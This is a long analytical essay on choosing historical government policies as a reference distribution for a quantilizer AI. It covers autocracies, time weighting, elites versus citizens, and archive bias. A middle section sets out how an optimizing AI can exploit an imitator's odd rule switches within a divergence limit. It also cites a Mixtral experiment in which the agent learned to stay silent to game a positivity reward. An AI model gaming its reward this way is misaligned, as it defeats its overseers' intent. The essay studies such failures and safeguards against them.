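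Studies disagree on whether China promotes its officials by merit. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no sign that strong economic growth earned officials a higher rank in the party's Central Committee. Education, revenue collection and ties to senior leaders mattered more. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to win promotion. If Li and Zhou were right, officials had a strong reason to exaggerate growth, so an AI's builder could not use reported growth to identify the most capable ones.

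Even if Bell is right, his argument supports including only governments that select able leaders, and most autocracies make no serious attempt to do so. The columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, praised one-party rule by "a reasonably enlightened group of people". A builder would have to identify such groups without relying on their own reports of success.

### Excluding regimes or excluding acts

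Builders could give autocracies a small weight instead of excluding them. They could also include every regime but leave out particular acts, such as massacres, enslavement and torture.

In an invented example, democracies and autocracies start with equal weight, and 0.1% of democratic policies and 1% of autocratic policies are disastrous. A list of forbidden acts rules out half of the disastrous democratic policies and 80% of the disastrous autocratic ones. Autocracies adopt one excellent policy 1% of the time, and democracies never adopt it.

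| Rule | Disaster rate | Ceiling at q = 0.1 | Highest chance of picking the excellent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 0.55% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Exclude autocracies | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Give autocracies 10% of the weight | 0.19% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Exclude forbidden acts | 0.125% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Give autocracies 10% and exclude forbidden acts | 0.065% | 0.65% | 1% |

Excluding individual acts works almost as well as excluding autocracies. It also keeps the excellent policy and removes the crimes of democracies. But somebody has to read and code every policy, whereas excluding regimes requires only one label for each country and year.

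The list of acts would also miss many disasters. China's leaders caused 30 million people to starve without ordering it, by collectivizing farms, taking too much grain and silencing those who reported the results. A ban on mass killing would cover none of these measures. Regimes also hide their intentions, as Nazi officials did when they described deportations to death camps as "resettlement". If the list covered only 40% of autocratic disasters, the ceiling for excluding acts alone would rise from 1.25% to 3.25%. If the list were combined with a 10% weight for autocracies, the ceiling would rise only from 0.65% to 1.05%.

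The combined rule is therefore the best choice when builders can't be sure how well their list works. Classification errors also do less damage under this rule, because a builder can reduce a country's weight gradually as its democracy score falls. A country near the boundary, such as the United States on some measures, would then lose only part of its influence. The main weakness is that 10% is arbitrary, so builders should check how much the AI's choices change at 5% and 20%.

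### Whether a list of forbidden acts is circular

One might object that a reference distribution is supposed to guide an AI because nobody can write down all human values. If the builders remove acts they consider wrong, they seem to rely on the same values they could not specify.

The builders need only admit that their moral knowledge is incomplete, and the objection would succeed only if they claimed to have none. They can be certain that massacre is wrong without knowing which of a thousand tax laws will quietly damage the courts. They can put the harms they are able to name on the list and rely on the reference distribution to limit the rest. The quantilizer's guarantee already depends on some moral judgement, since nobody can say that past policies did little harm without deciding what counts as harm.

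Excluding autocracies is no more neutral than excluding massacres. It relies on the view that only elected governments deserve imitation, which Bell denies, while he and his critics agree that massacres should not be imitated. More than 150 states have joined the Genocide Convention of 1948, including China, Saudi Arabia, North Korea and most democracies. This is evidence of what governments will endorse in public, not of how they behave. Rwanda joined in 1975, and its government organized a genocide in 1994.

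The charge of circularity becomes stronger as the list grows. Governments disagree about the death penalty, conscription, abortion and religious law, and a builder who banned one side's policies would be imposing a personal opinion and calling it safety. There is also less agreement further back in time, since many ancient states enslaved defeated peoples and boasted about it. Builders who forbid slavery are overruling those states, and they should say so. Where living traditions still disagree, builders should leave the policies in and let the weights determine how likely each one is.

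## Recent decades or the whole of recorded history

A list of forbidden acts removes the slave laws of ancient states, but builders must still decide how much weight to give everything else those states did. They could use only policies from the last fifty years or go back to the first written laws, more than 4,000 years ago.

Recent policies fit present conditions because governments wrote them for countries with electricity, central banks and mass schooling. Most of those governments also at least claimed to treat their citizens as equals. But fifty years is too short to reveal slow consequences. The effects of a 2015 pension reform, for example, have had only eleven years to appear. Recent governments also share many assumptions, including mistaken ones.

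Including older periods adds policy options that a catalogue of recent decades could miss. For example, long imprisonment became the usual penalty for serious crime only in the last 250 years or so. A catalogue of recent decades would make it look like the only option, whereas one that covered earlier periods would include compensation to the victim's family, exile and mutilation. The longer catalogue would also include a great deal about problems that have disappeared, such as who should rule for an infant king.

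### Weighting policies by age

Builders don't need a sharp cut-off. They can reduce a policy's weight steadily with its age, using the rule

w = 2^(−age/h),

where h is the half-life, the number of years it takes for the weight to halve. With a half-life of 50 years, a policy from 50 years ago counts half as much as a current one, and a policy from 200 years ago counts one-sixteenth.

Builders should count a policy's age from the last year it was in force. Germany has had compulsory health insurance since 1883, and counting from then would give it about a seventh of full weight even though it is still the law. Builders should also apply the rule to each year of government as a whole, then divide that year's weight among its recorded laws. If 1,000 laws survive from each recent year and 10 from 1826, weighting each law separately would give 1826 only 1/1,600 of a recent year's weight.

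The table below uses an invented record of 5,000 years, with ten fully independent cases per century and no disasters. Kish's formula for unequal weights gives the effective number of cases.

| Half-life | Weight on the last 50 years | Weight on policies over 200 years old | Effective number of cases | 95% upper limit on the disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50% | 6% | 14 | 19% |
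| 100 years | 29% | 25% | 29 | 10% |
| 200 years | 16% | 50% | 58 | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 3.5% | 87% | 271 | 1.1% |
| No discount | 1% | 96% | 500 | 0.6% |

Doubling a short half-life doubles the evidence. When q is 0.1, a half-life of 1,000 years gives a ceiling of about 11%, while a half-life of 50 years gives no ceiling.

Real history does contain disasters, however. A longer half-life makes the estimated disaster rate more precise, but it also brings in more disasters. If 5% of policies over 200 years old were disastrous, compared with 0.5% of later ones, the overall rate would be 0.8% with a half-life of 50 years and 4.4% with a half-life of 1,000.

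Age is also only a rough guide to whether an old situation resembles the present one. In 2020, the city closures during the 1918 influenza pandemic were a closer precedent than most health policy of the 1990s. Half-lives should therefore differ by subject. Telecommunications rules might have a half-life of 20 years, while flood defence and famine relief, where the underlying problem has changed less, could have one of 200 years or more. These numbers are judgements, so builders should check whether halving or doubling them changes what the AI does.

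### Whether moral progress justifies dropping the past

The usual argument for a short half-life is moral. In 1800 slavery was lawful across most of the world, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (Leach et al., 2023) lists abolition among several positive trends, along with universal human rights and declines in prejudice and violence. It also finds that moral concern widened in the language of historical texts. Such language is weaker evidence of how people behaved, since factory farming spread while concern for animals was growing in print.

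The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend the idea of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), arguing that people extend moral concern to outsiders when life is safe and prosperous, and tend to withdraw it when war, disease or scarcity returns. Michael Huemer goes further in a 2016 paper, arguing that many societies have moved towards liberal values over the centuries and that the best explanation is that people are discovering moral truths. Galton's problem weakens this argument, because societies that copied one another do not provide independent evidence.

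John Gray, a prominent doubter of moral progress, argues in *Heresies* (2004) that scientific knowledge accumulates but gains in ethics and politics do not, and that a society can lose them within a generation. An essay in The Philosopher lists arguments against saying that slavery was always wrong. One is that the few ancient opponents of slavery could not have known it was wrong before the arguments against it had won, and that there may be no truth where nobody has knowledge. Another is that the statement has no use, unlike a condemnation of forced labour in today's diamond mines, which can rouse opposition. But the statement is useful to AI builders, because they must decide whether an AI may copy Roman labour law, and the answer does not depend on whether the Romans could have known better.

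A policy's date does not establish whether it was right or wrong. The last hundred years include the Holocaust and China's great famine, and the moral case against Roman slavery is no reason to exclude Roman aqueducts. Moral progress therefore justifies removing particular acts rather than whole centuries from the catalogue of reference policies.

If grave wrongs are a reason to exclude past societies, they may be a reason to exclude present ones too. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that almost every past society committed grave wrongs that most of its members accepted, so present societies probably do too. If later generations found such wrongs in each of the last ten centuries, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance that a pattern will continue, puts the chance that this century contains one at roughly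 92%. The centuries are not independent, because slavery ran through all of them, but even three independent cases would give 80%.

In her work on American slavery, Elizabeth Anderson argues that abstract principles settled little, because slaveholders disputed how they applied, and that resistance by Black Americans did more to correct the error. One country's history cannot establish a general rule, but if she is right, present wrongs are most likely to persist where the victims cannot resist, as with animals and people not yet born.

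Asking an AI to find these blind spots may not work well. The forum post *Token and Taboo* points out that developers train language models to be harmless by current norms, which might make the models worse at questioning current taboos. In America in 1850, it would have been taboo to say there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships.

A catalogue limited to the present could also preserve the present's mistakes. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use mathematical models of societies in which people often consult AI, and warn that values can become locked in if the AI's alignment does not adapt. Updating the catalogue creates a different problem if the AI's decisions are added to it. With a half-life of 50 years, the AI's decisions would carry half of the weight after it had been in office for 50 years. If each generation of the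 AI took its reference only from the previous generation's decisions, with q at 0.1, a policy that human governments chose once in a thousand times could become certain after three generations. Builders should therefore add only decisions that people made themselves, though these will become harder to identify as officials take more advice from AI.

### An attempt to model nine centuries of values

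In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to address lock-in by having AI systems learn how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to retrain two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model for each century from the 13th to the 21st. The 18 resulting models stood in for the people of their centuries. To measure a model's values, they asked it 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews and combined the answers into scores on 19 dimensions.

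They then set three tasks for a separate AI. The score in each depends on how closely one set of values matches another.

| Task | What the AI had to do | Best score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | Keep up with each century's values | 7.0 | 8 |
| PG-Predict | Anticipate the values of later centuries | 31.7 | 45 |
| PG-Coevolve | Influence a simulated population without holding back its moral change | 39.0 | 45 |

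Simply retraining the AI on each century's values gave the best results in the first two tasks. Methods that projected past trends forward did slightly worse at prediction, with scores of 29.8 to 31.3, when they used the same training technique. With a different technique, the more elaborate projection method won by 29.5 to 23.3. It also came narrowly first in PG-Coevolve. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the results are too mixed to show that anyone can forecast moral change.

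The high scores are also less impressive than they look. On some dimensions the models' values barely differed between centuries, so an AI whose values never changed might have scored well. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and the researchers used another modern model to clean the historical sources and convert older English to modern English. The collection is 99.94% English, so it provides little evidence of how values changed in most of the world.

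A deeper flaw of PG-Predict as a measure of progress is that it rewards an AI for matching later values even when they are worse. Applied over a single decade, it would have given a high score to an AI in Germany in 1928 that predicted the values of 1938.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places ProgressGym in a growing body of work on alignment that adapts over time. That work includes a proposal to judge an AI by how well it satisfies different parties over a whole course of events.

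### Models that have learned only from old text

Other researchers avoid modern influence by training models from scratch on old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that even carefully worded instructions cannot remove what a modern model has learned about later events. Their model, Ranke-4B, has versions with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English written between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one of the largest of these models, talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

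A model like these could estimate how likely a cabinet in 1912 was to choose an option that no surviving document discusses. These estimates would fill gaps in the catalogue if the model really reflected only its own period.

A clean cut-off is difficult to achieve. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Liu (2026) had a harder task with classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840*, because the available books have no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model was meant to stop at 1840 but could name the reign that began in 1851.

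After Liu re-dated and cleaned the collection, a new model gave events after 1840 a surprise score about 38% higher than events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. But the collection still contained at least four later books and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. When models had to write passages that suited a particular author and date, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, and talkie scored only 33, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Talkie narrowly came first when the researchers measured how much probability each open model gave to authentic answers. This second test matters more for a reference distribution, since a quantilizer needs accurate probabilities and not just one plausible answer. Underwood and colleagues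 conclude that no model they tested is yet reliable enough for research that depends on such probabilities.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that historical language models capture the structure of surviving archives, not the minds or populations of the past. Even a perfect model of old text would therefore not be a model of old governments. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on Polish texts written before 1918, probably also reproduce the prejudices of the period, so builders would need to screen their suggestions just as they screen the historical record.

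Historical models may be more useful for correcting the builders' picture of the past. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral, although repeated surveys suggest little change. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to predict how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would answer morally or culturally contested questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her.

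Beforehand, both groups thought people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than they do today. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.80 points in the talkie group and 0.61 in the other. Afterwards, the gap had disappeared in the talkie group and was still 0.54 in the other. Citizens who help choose historical periods for an AI could benefit from a similar exercise.

### Situations that no period contains

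Some situations, such as an AI setting national policy, have no precedent in any period. In those cases, builders would have to rely on a model that predicts what trusted people would do. Cohen and colleagues show that this approach can fail even if those people would never do anything terrible.

A model might assign probability to every possible rule for how officials behave, giving simpler rules more. One rule is that officials always obey the constitution. Another is that they obey it until people settle permanently on Mars, and from then on do whatever maximizes reported growth. Both rules fit the whole of history equally well, so history cannot show which is correct. The second rule is longer and therefore less likely, but if it takes only 20 more bits to write down, the model must still give it about a millionth of the probability of the first. When the settlement is founded, the model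 will therefore assign some probability to conduct that no real official would choose.

An AI optimizing for growth can exploit this. Developers often limit such an AI's total divergence from the imitator, but switching to the second rule would use up only about 20 bits of that limit. After the switch, the AI can follow the rule indefinitely with almost no further divergence.

More historical data adds little protection. As the record gets longer, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe, which increases the penalty for the switch. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

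A quantilizer is less exposed, because with q at 0.1 a single choice can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most one in 100,000. But these increases multiply over successive choices, as with the three annual budgets. The limit is also relative to the imitator, which can be more dangerous than the people it copies.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, while an AI agent wrote the teacher's and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

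The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring system rated this silence as neutral and gave it half marks. An allowance of 10 nats lets the agent switch to behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the original Mixtral conversations better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

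The experiment supports an important step in the argument, which is that an imitator can give simple, unnatural behaviour more probability than people would, and an optimizer can find that behaviour. But a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and the theorem describes an ideal learner that no computer can run.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that asks a human when it is unsure. It keeps every model of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it.

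For example, suppose that two models of a finance ministry are plausible during a bank run.

| Action | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee deposits | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Close the banks for a week | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Seize the banks | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a human | – | – | 20% |

If the set of plausible models includes the correct one, the imitator can never make an action more likely than the humans themselves would, so it gives zero probability to anything they would never do. A quantilizer that used this imitator would therefore keep its original ceiling relative to the real people. Cohen and colleagues' method can make it very likely that the correct model stays in the set, as long as it was among the initial candidates. The chance that the imitator asks for help also falls towards zero over time.

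Nobody knows how to build this imitator in practice. The exact calculation is intractable, so the method remains untested. Developers could approximate it by comparing several neural networks, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe could occur, because the networks might all overlook the same possibility. The restriction could also prevent an AI from finding policies much better than any that humans would consider.

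The method also needs people who can answer, perhaps within hours during a bank run or an epidemic. These people would have no precedent to follow either, although voters could at least hold them responsible. Because only living people can answer, an AI in a new situation would depend on their judgement whatever half-life its builders had chosen.

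## Rulers, officials or ordinary citizens

The people who answer an AI's questions in a crisis could be ministers, civil servants or randomly chosen voters. Builders face the same choice about whose past decisions to put in the catalogue. Several groups shape most laws. In Britain, civil servants draft a bill, ministers approve it, members of Parliament vote on it, and judges later decide what it means. A catalogue of laws in force combines all their choices, while a catalogue of civil servants' proposals would include many that ministers rejected.

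### Binding decisions and survey answers

Ministers, legislators, officials and judges make decisions that take effect, but their options are limited. Judges can rule only on the disputes people bring to them, and legislators usually vote with their party. Ordinary citizens have made far fewer binding decisions, nearly all in referendums. Swiss voters have decided more than 600 national questions since 1848, but they could usually only accept or reject a text.

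Most of what researchers know about citizens' wishes comes from surveys, where a careless answer has no consequences for the respondent. In 2016, voters in Maine rejected background checks on private gun sales by 52% to 48%, although national polls regularly found more than 80% of Americans in favour. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a researcher describes matching about 200 US state ballot initiatives with estimates of public opinion. AI builders could use these comparisons to estimate how much to adjust survey answers, at least on subjects that reach the ballot.

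### Whether politicians decide differently

If politicians and citizens would make the same choices, AI builders could use the plentiful records of politicians to represent everyone. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested this in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The researchers typically varied one detail of a scenario at random and measured how much it changed people's decisions. Across 162 comparisons, the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in only 12%, after correcting for the number of tests.

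Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed this result but found a weakness in it. They removed placebo tests and other unsuitable cases, which left 139 comparisons. Only 28 of the experimental changes significantly affected the public, and only 30 significantly affected elites. When a change affects neither group, the two will look alike even if they think differently. Among the 30 changes that did affect elites, 63% affected the public to a significantly different degree. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because chance is more likely to have inflated the effects that reached significance.

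Kertzer also compared the answers of 5,741 American foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public to the same questions between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. It rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences, which suggests that these differences explain much of the disagreement. The unadjusted figures matter more for builders, because a catalogue contains the decisions of countries' actual leaders. Guntermann and Lenz found a higher unadjusted correlation, 0.87, in experiments that covered other subjects as well as foreign policy.

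### How much depends on the person at the top

A ruler's personal influence on the economy is hard to measure because economic trouble often causes rulers to lose power. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They measured how much growth changed between the five years before each death and the five years after, and compared this with the usual variation in that country's growth. Growth changed by more than chance would explain. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

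"Do Leaders Matter?", by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, detected an effect of national leaders on economic growth only among autocrats. It estimated that a one-standard-deviation change in the quality of an autocrat changes annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, and the effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties. Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

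Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and checked whether the real order fitted the economic record better than the shuffled ones. They too found larger effects in autocracies, though they report that the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings find that leaders vary at least as much in democracies. Berry and Fowler also found that US governors influence public finances and crime, but saw no evidence of similar influence by mayors. Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, adapted the test for pre-modern rulers.

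Giving extra weight to rulers with good growth records is likely to reward mostly luck. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and Jones and Olken's figures suggest why. In their data, a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If years are independent, chance alone gives the average over five years in office a standard deviation of 6/√5, or 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for real differences between leaders. The leaders themselves would then account for less than a quarter of the variance in five-year records.

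### Whose wishes American policy follows

Laws made by politicians might reflect what citizens want. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tested this for the United States using 1,779 policy issues from national surveys between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed change, they estimated support among middle-income people and affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income), then checked whether the government made the change within four years. Each group's support predicted the outcome when analyzed alone. In a model that included the preferences of both groups and of organized interests, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.03 for middle-income people.

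It is hard to separate the influence of the rich from that of the middle-income group because they mostly wanted the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien calculate in *When do the rich win* that the two groups agreed on more than 90% of the questions, and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which preferences overlapped as much as in the real surveys. Even when the true coefficient for the middle-income group was 0.4, the original method estimated it as near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens disputes the simulation. Bashir also notes that the original model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

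In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) accepts that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but describes them as lucky that richer people want the same ones. The political scientist Peter Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that both groups get the policies they favour fairly often, and that he and Gilens disagree mainly about how often this happens and how much it matters.

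Enns (2026) makes a more basic objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Enns argues that Gilens's earlier research created a statistical illusion by leaving out policies on which income groups agreed. The following invented example has the same form.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
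| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Across all four policies, support among the poor has no relationship with adoption. But when the policies are split into those the rich like more (A and B) and those the poor like more (C and D), the policy with more support among the poor is more likely to pass within each pair. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Enns concludes that policy does respond to people on low incomes.

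However, a government that ignored the poor completely could produce the same table. In every row, the chance of adoption is 15% plus half the support among the rich. Within each pair, adoption rises with the poor's support only because the rich's support rises too. Enns's own analysis shows that policies are more likely to pass when the affluent want them more than other groups do. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns that this sounds close to the usual understanding of Gilens's work. Enns replied that the affluent gain nothing when a policy most of them oppose becomes law.

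Nobody in this dispute has shown that the US government ignores ordinary citizens. The data are also of little use for studying the very rich, who earn far more than the people at the 90th percentile used to represent high earners. Income groups agree on many subjects, so builders can use American laws as a fair guide to middle-class wishes on those subjects, but only for proposals that pollsters asked about. One reader of Gelman's post suggests that an idea needs support from part of the elite to get on the agenda. If so, the surveys leave out the proposals on which ordinary people and elites differ most.

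### What rulers and officials contribute

Ministers and officials usually know more about a policy than the public does. They see confidential advice, hear from the agencies that must carry out the policy and learn which earlier plans failed. They can also lose their jobs if a policy goes badly. Above all, the AI's builder can check the results of their policies.

In *The Expertise Paradox*, Pereira and Öhberg used experiments with Swedish politicians to study a drawback of knowledge, namely how expertise makes representatives more confident in their own positions and more inclined to discount voters who disagree. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* reports that people in general overestimate how many others share their views. It also reports that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles, and that correcting the error hardly changes the politicians'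 opinions. In experiments reported in *Use My Words against Me*, many US state and local politicians were no more committed to democratic principles than the public.

The record of rulers also excludes most of humanity. No national parliament had a female member until Finland elected 19 women in 1907, and women still hold about 27% of parliamentary seats worldwide. In the United States, people from working-class jobs have rarely held more than about 2% of seats in Congress. *Keeping Workers Off the Ballot* (Carnes 2016) examines whether party leaders and other recruiters are partly responsible because they encourage fewer workers to run. People who seek power may also be more ambitious than others, and those who gain it can use it to protect their own interests.

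These gaps affect what governments do. India reserves a third of village council leaderships for women, and some states chose the reserved villages at random. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Chattopadhyay and Duflo found that councils with reserved leaderships invested more in what women had asked for, such as drinking water. Class may matter too. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) asked business students at an Ivy League university, whom they treat as future elites, to divide earnings between workers. The students left much more inequality than average Americans did, whether the inequality came from luck or performance.

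### What citizens decide after deliberation

Citizens live with the consequences of policy, and most have no political career to protect. A random sample of them includes women and the poor roughly in proportion to their share of the population. But many citizens have had little reason to study pensions or water law. A citizens' assembly tries to solve this by having a randomly selected group hear evidence and discuss it over several weekends before voting on recommendations.

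Ireland has put several such recommendations to a referendum. Its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In the Convention, 79% of members supported same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the constitutional ban on abortion. In that assembly, 64% of members supported access to abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban in 2018.

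Voters do not always agree with an assembly. The Convention narrowly favoured lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, but 73% of voters rejected the change on the same day they approved same-sex marriage. In 2024, voters rejected by large margins two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work. The government had, however, altered that assembly's wording.

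Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, measure how discussion changes opinions. Organizers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefings and time with experts and one another, and then ask the same questions again. Electricity companies in Texas held eight of these polls between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies later invested in wind power, and Texas now produces more of it than any other state.

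Deliberation has its own weaknesses as a source of policies. The organizers choose the question, the briefing papers and the experts, all of which can influence the answer. Voters can't remove the members if their plan fails. Nearly all the examples come from democracies in the last few decades, so they add little evidence about other traditions of government.

### Using AI to gather citizens' choices

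Assemblies are slow and expensive, so AI companies have looked for ways to consult more people. Anthropic published one such experiment in October 2023, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) later described it in full. Anthropic trains its language models to follow a "constitution", a written list of principles. For the experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers kept the principles that had support across the main opinion groups, combined similar ones and trained a model on the result.

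The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. The model trained on it did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as the one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the process a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. Requiring support across opinion groups reduces this problem, but a minority too small to form its own group could still be outvoted every time.

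Later work deals with what happens after the vote. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had checked how closely a model trained in this way follows each of its principles. In its tests, models obeyed prohibitions better than positive instructions. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public agrees on objectives and experts write rules to achieve them. Its objectives for conversations about mental health had the support of at least 96% of Americans. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and had changed some of its rules in response.

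These projects produce principles for chatbots, but a reference distribution needs specific policies. Nearly everyone might agree that a budget should be fair and prudent, but a quantilizer cannot use that agreement to choose between two budgets.

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), comes closer because it works on questions of public policy. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticize the statement with the best overall ranking, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human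 mediators 56% of the time, and the groups moved closer to agreement.

The system used a language model from 2022, and current models could probably draft better statements. But the system is meant to produce a single statement that the group can accept, whereas a reference distribution has to preserve disagreement. Builders would need to put the same question to many separate groups and count the answers. If 30 of 200 groups chose a cap on rents, the cap would have a probability of 15%.

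### Combining what people did with what they would choose

Unlike a government's past policies, citizens' proposals that nobody has carried out have no results to study. Builders therefore can't directly measure how often those proposals would end in disaster, and the quantilizer's guarantee depends on that rate.

Builders could still give citizens' proposals a small share of the weight. Suppose 90% of the reference distribution consists of policies that governments adopted, with a disaster rate of 0.2%, and the builders want an overall rate of at most 0.5%. The adopted policies contribute 0.18%, so the citizens' proposals can have a disaster rate of up to 3.2%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, builders would need more than 90 independent proposals that governments had carried out without a disaster. These are hard to find, because governments often drop or weaken what citizens'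 assemblies recommend. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government weakened or rejected many of them.

Citizens could also judge policies that governments have already tried. Builders would ask many randomly selected groups of citizens which policies they would accept after deliberation, and remove the rest. If the groups keep a share s of the catalogue by weight, each remaining policy becomes 1/s times as likely. Keeping half can therefore at most double the disaster rate, and only if every removed policy was harmless. With half the catalogue kept and q at 0.1, the AI would do at most 20 times as much expected harm as the original catalogue, however badly the citizens chose.

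This is probably the best way to use both kinds of evidence. It relies on governments' experience to estimate consequences, and gives women and the poor a say over policies they had little part in making. Proposals that no government has tried would still need a small weight of their own.

Builders should not let citizens remove individual policies just because they turned out badly. Suppose ten countries deregulated their banks in the same way and one had a financial crisis. If citizens remove only the law that preceded the crisis, the other nine will seem to carry no risk, although an AI that copied any of them would face the same one-in-ten risk. Citizens should therefore accept or reject that kind of deregulation as a whole, and builders should count the crisis in its disaster rate.

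## Western archives or the governing traditions of the whole world

Citizens can judge only the policies that builders show them, and builders will tend to start with the archives they can search and read. A catalogue can therefore draw heavily on Europe and North America even if its builders are willing to include every kind of regime and period.

Imagine two empires that each made 10,000 decisions. In the first, half of the records survive, libraries have digitized half of those, and software can read 90% of the scans. In the second, a fifth of the records survive, libraries have digitized a tenth of those, and software can read only half of the scans because the script is difficult. The builders will find 2,250 decisions from the first empire and 100 from the second, so the first will supply 96% of the entries even though nobody decided to exclude the second.

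Translation can remove policies too. An English translator may call a waqf, an Islamic endowment, a "charity". A coder who sees that word may leave the waqf out of a catalogue of public policy, although waqfs paid for many of the hospitals, schools and fountains in Ottoman cities. Categories have a similar effect. A village that shares out its water by custom will hardly appear in a collection of bills and hearings, because it produces neither.

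Counting entries by country can make coverage look broader than it is. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audits SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, and finds that 128 of its 4,326 questions concern Colombia. But 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and all 117 seem to come from one contributor. A test that demands a single written answer favours official founding dates over the history of the people who lived there earlier. A policy catalogue could similarly have 500 entries for a country, nearly all of them customs tariffs.

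### The imbalance in research on world history

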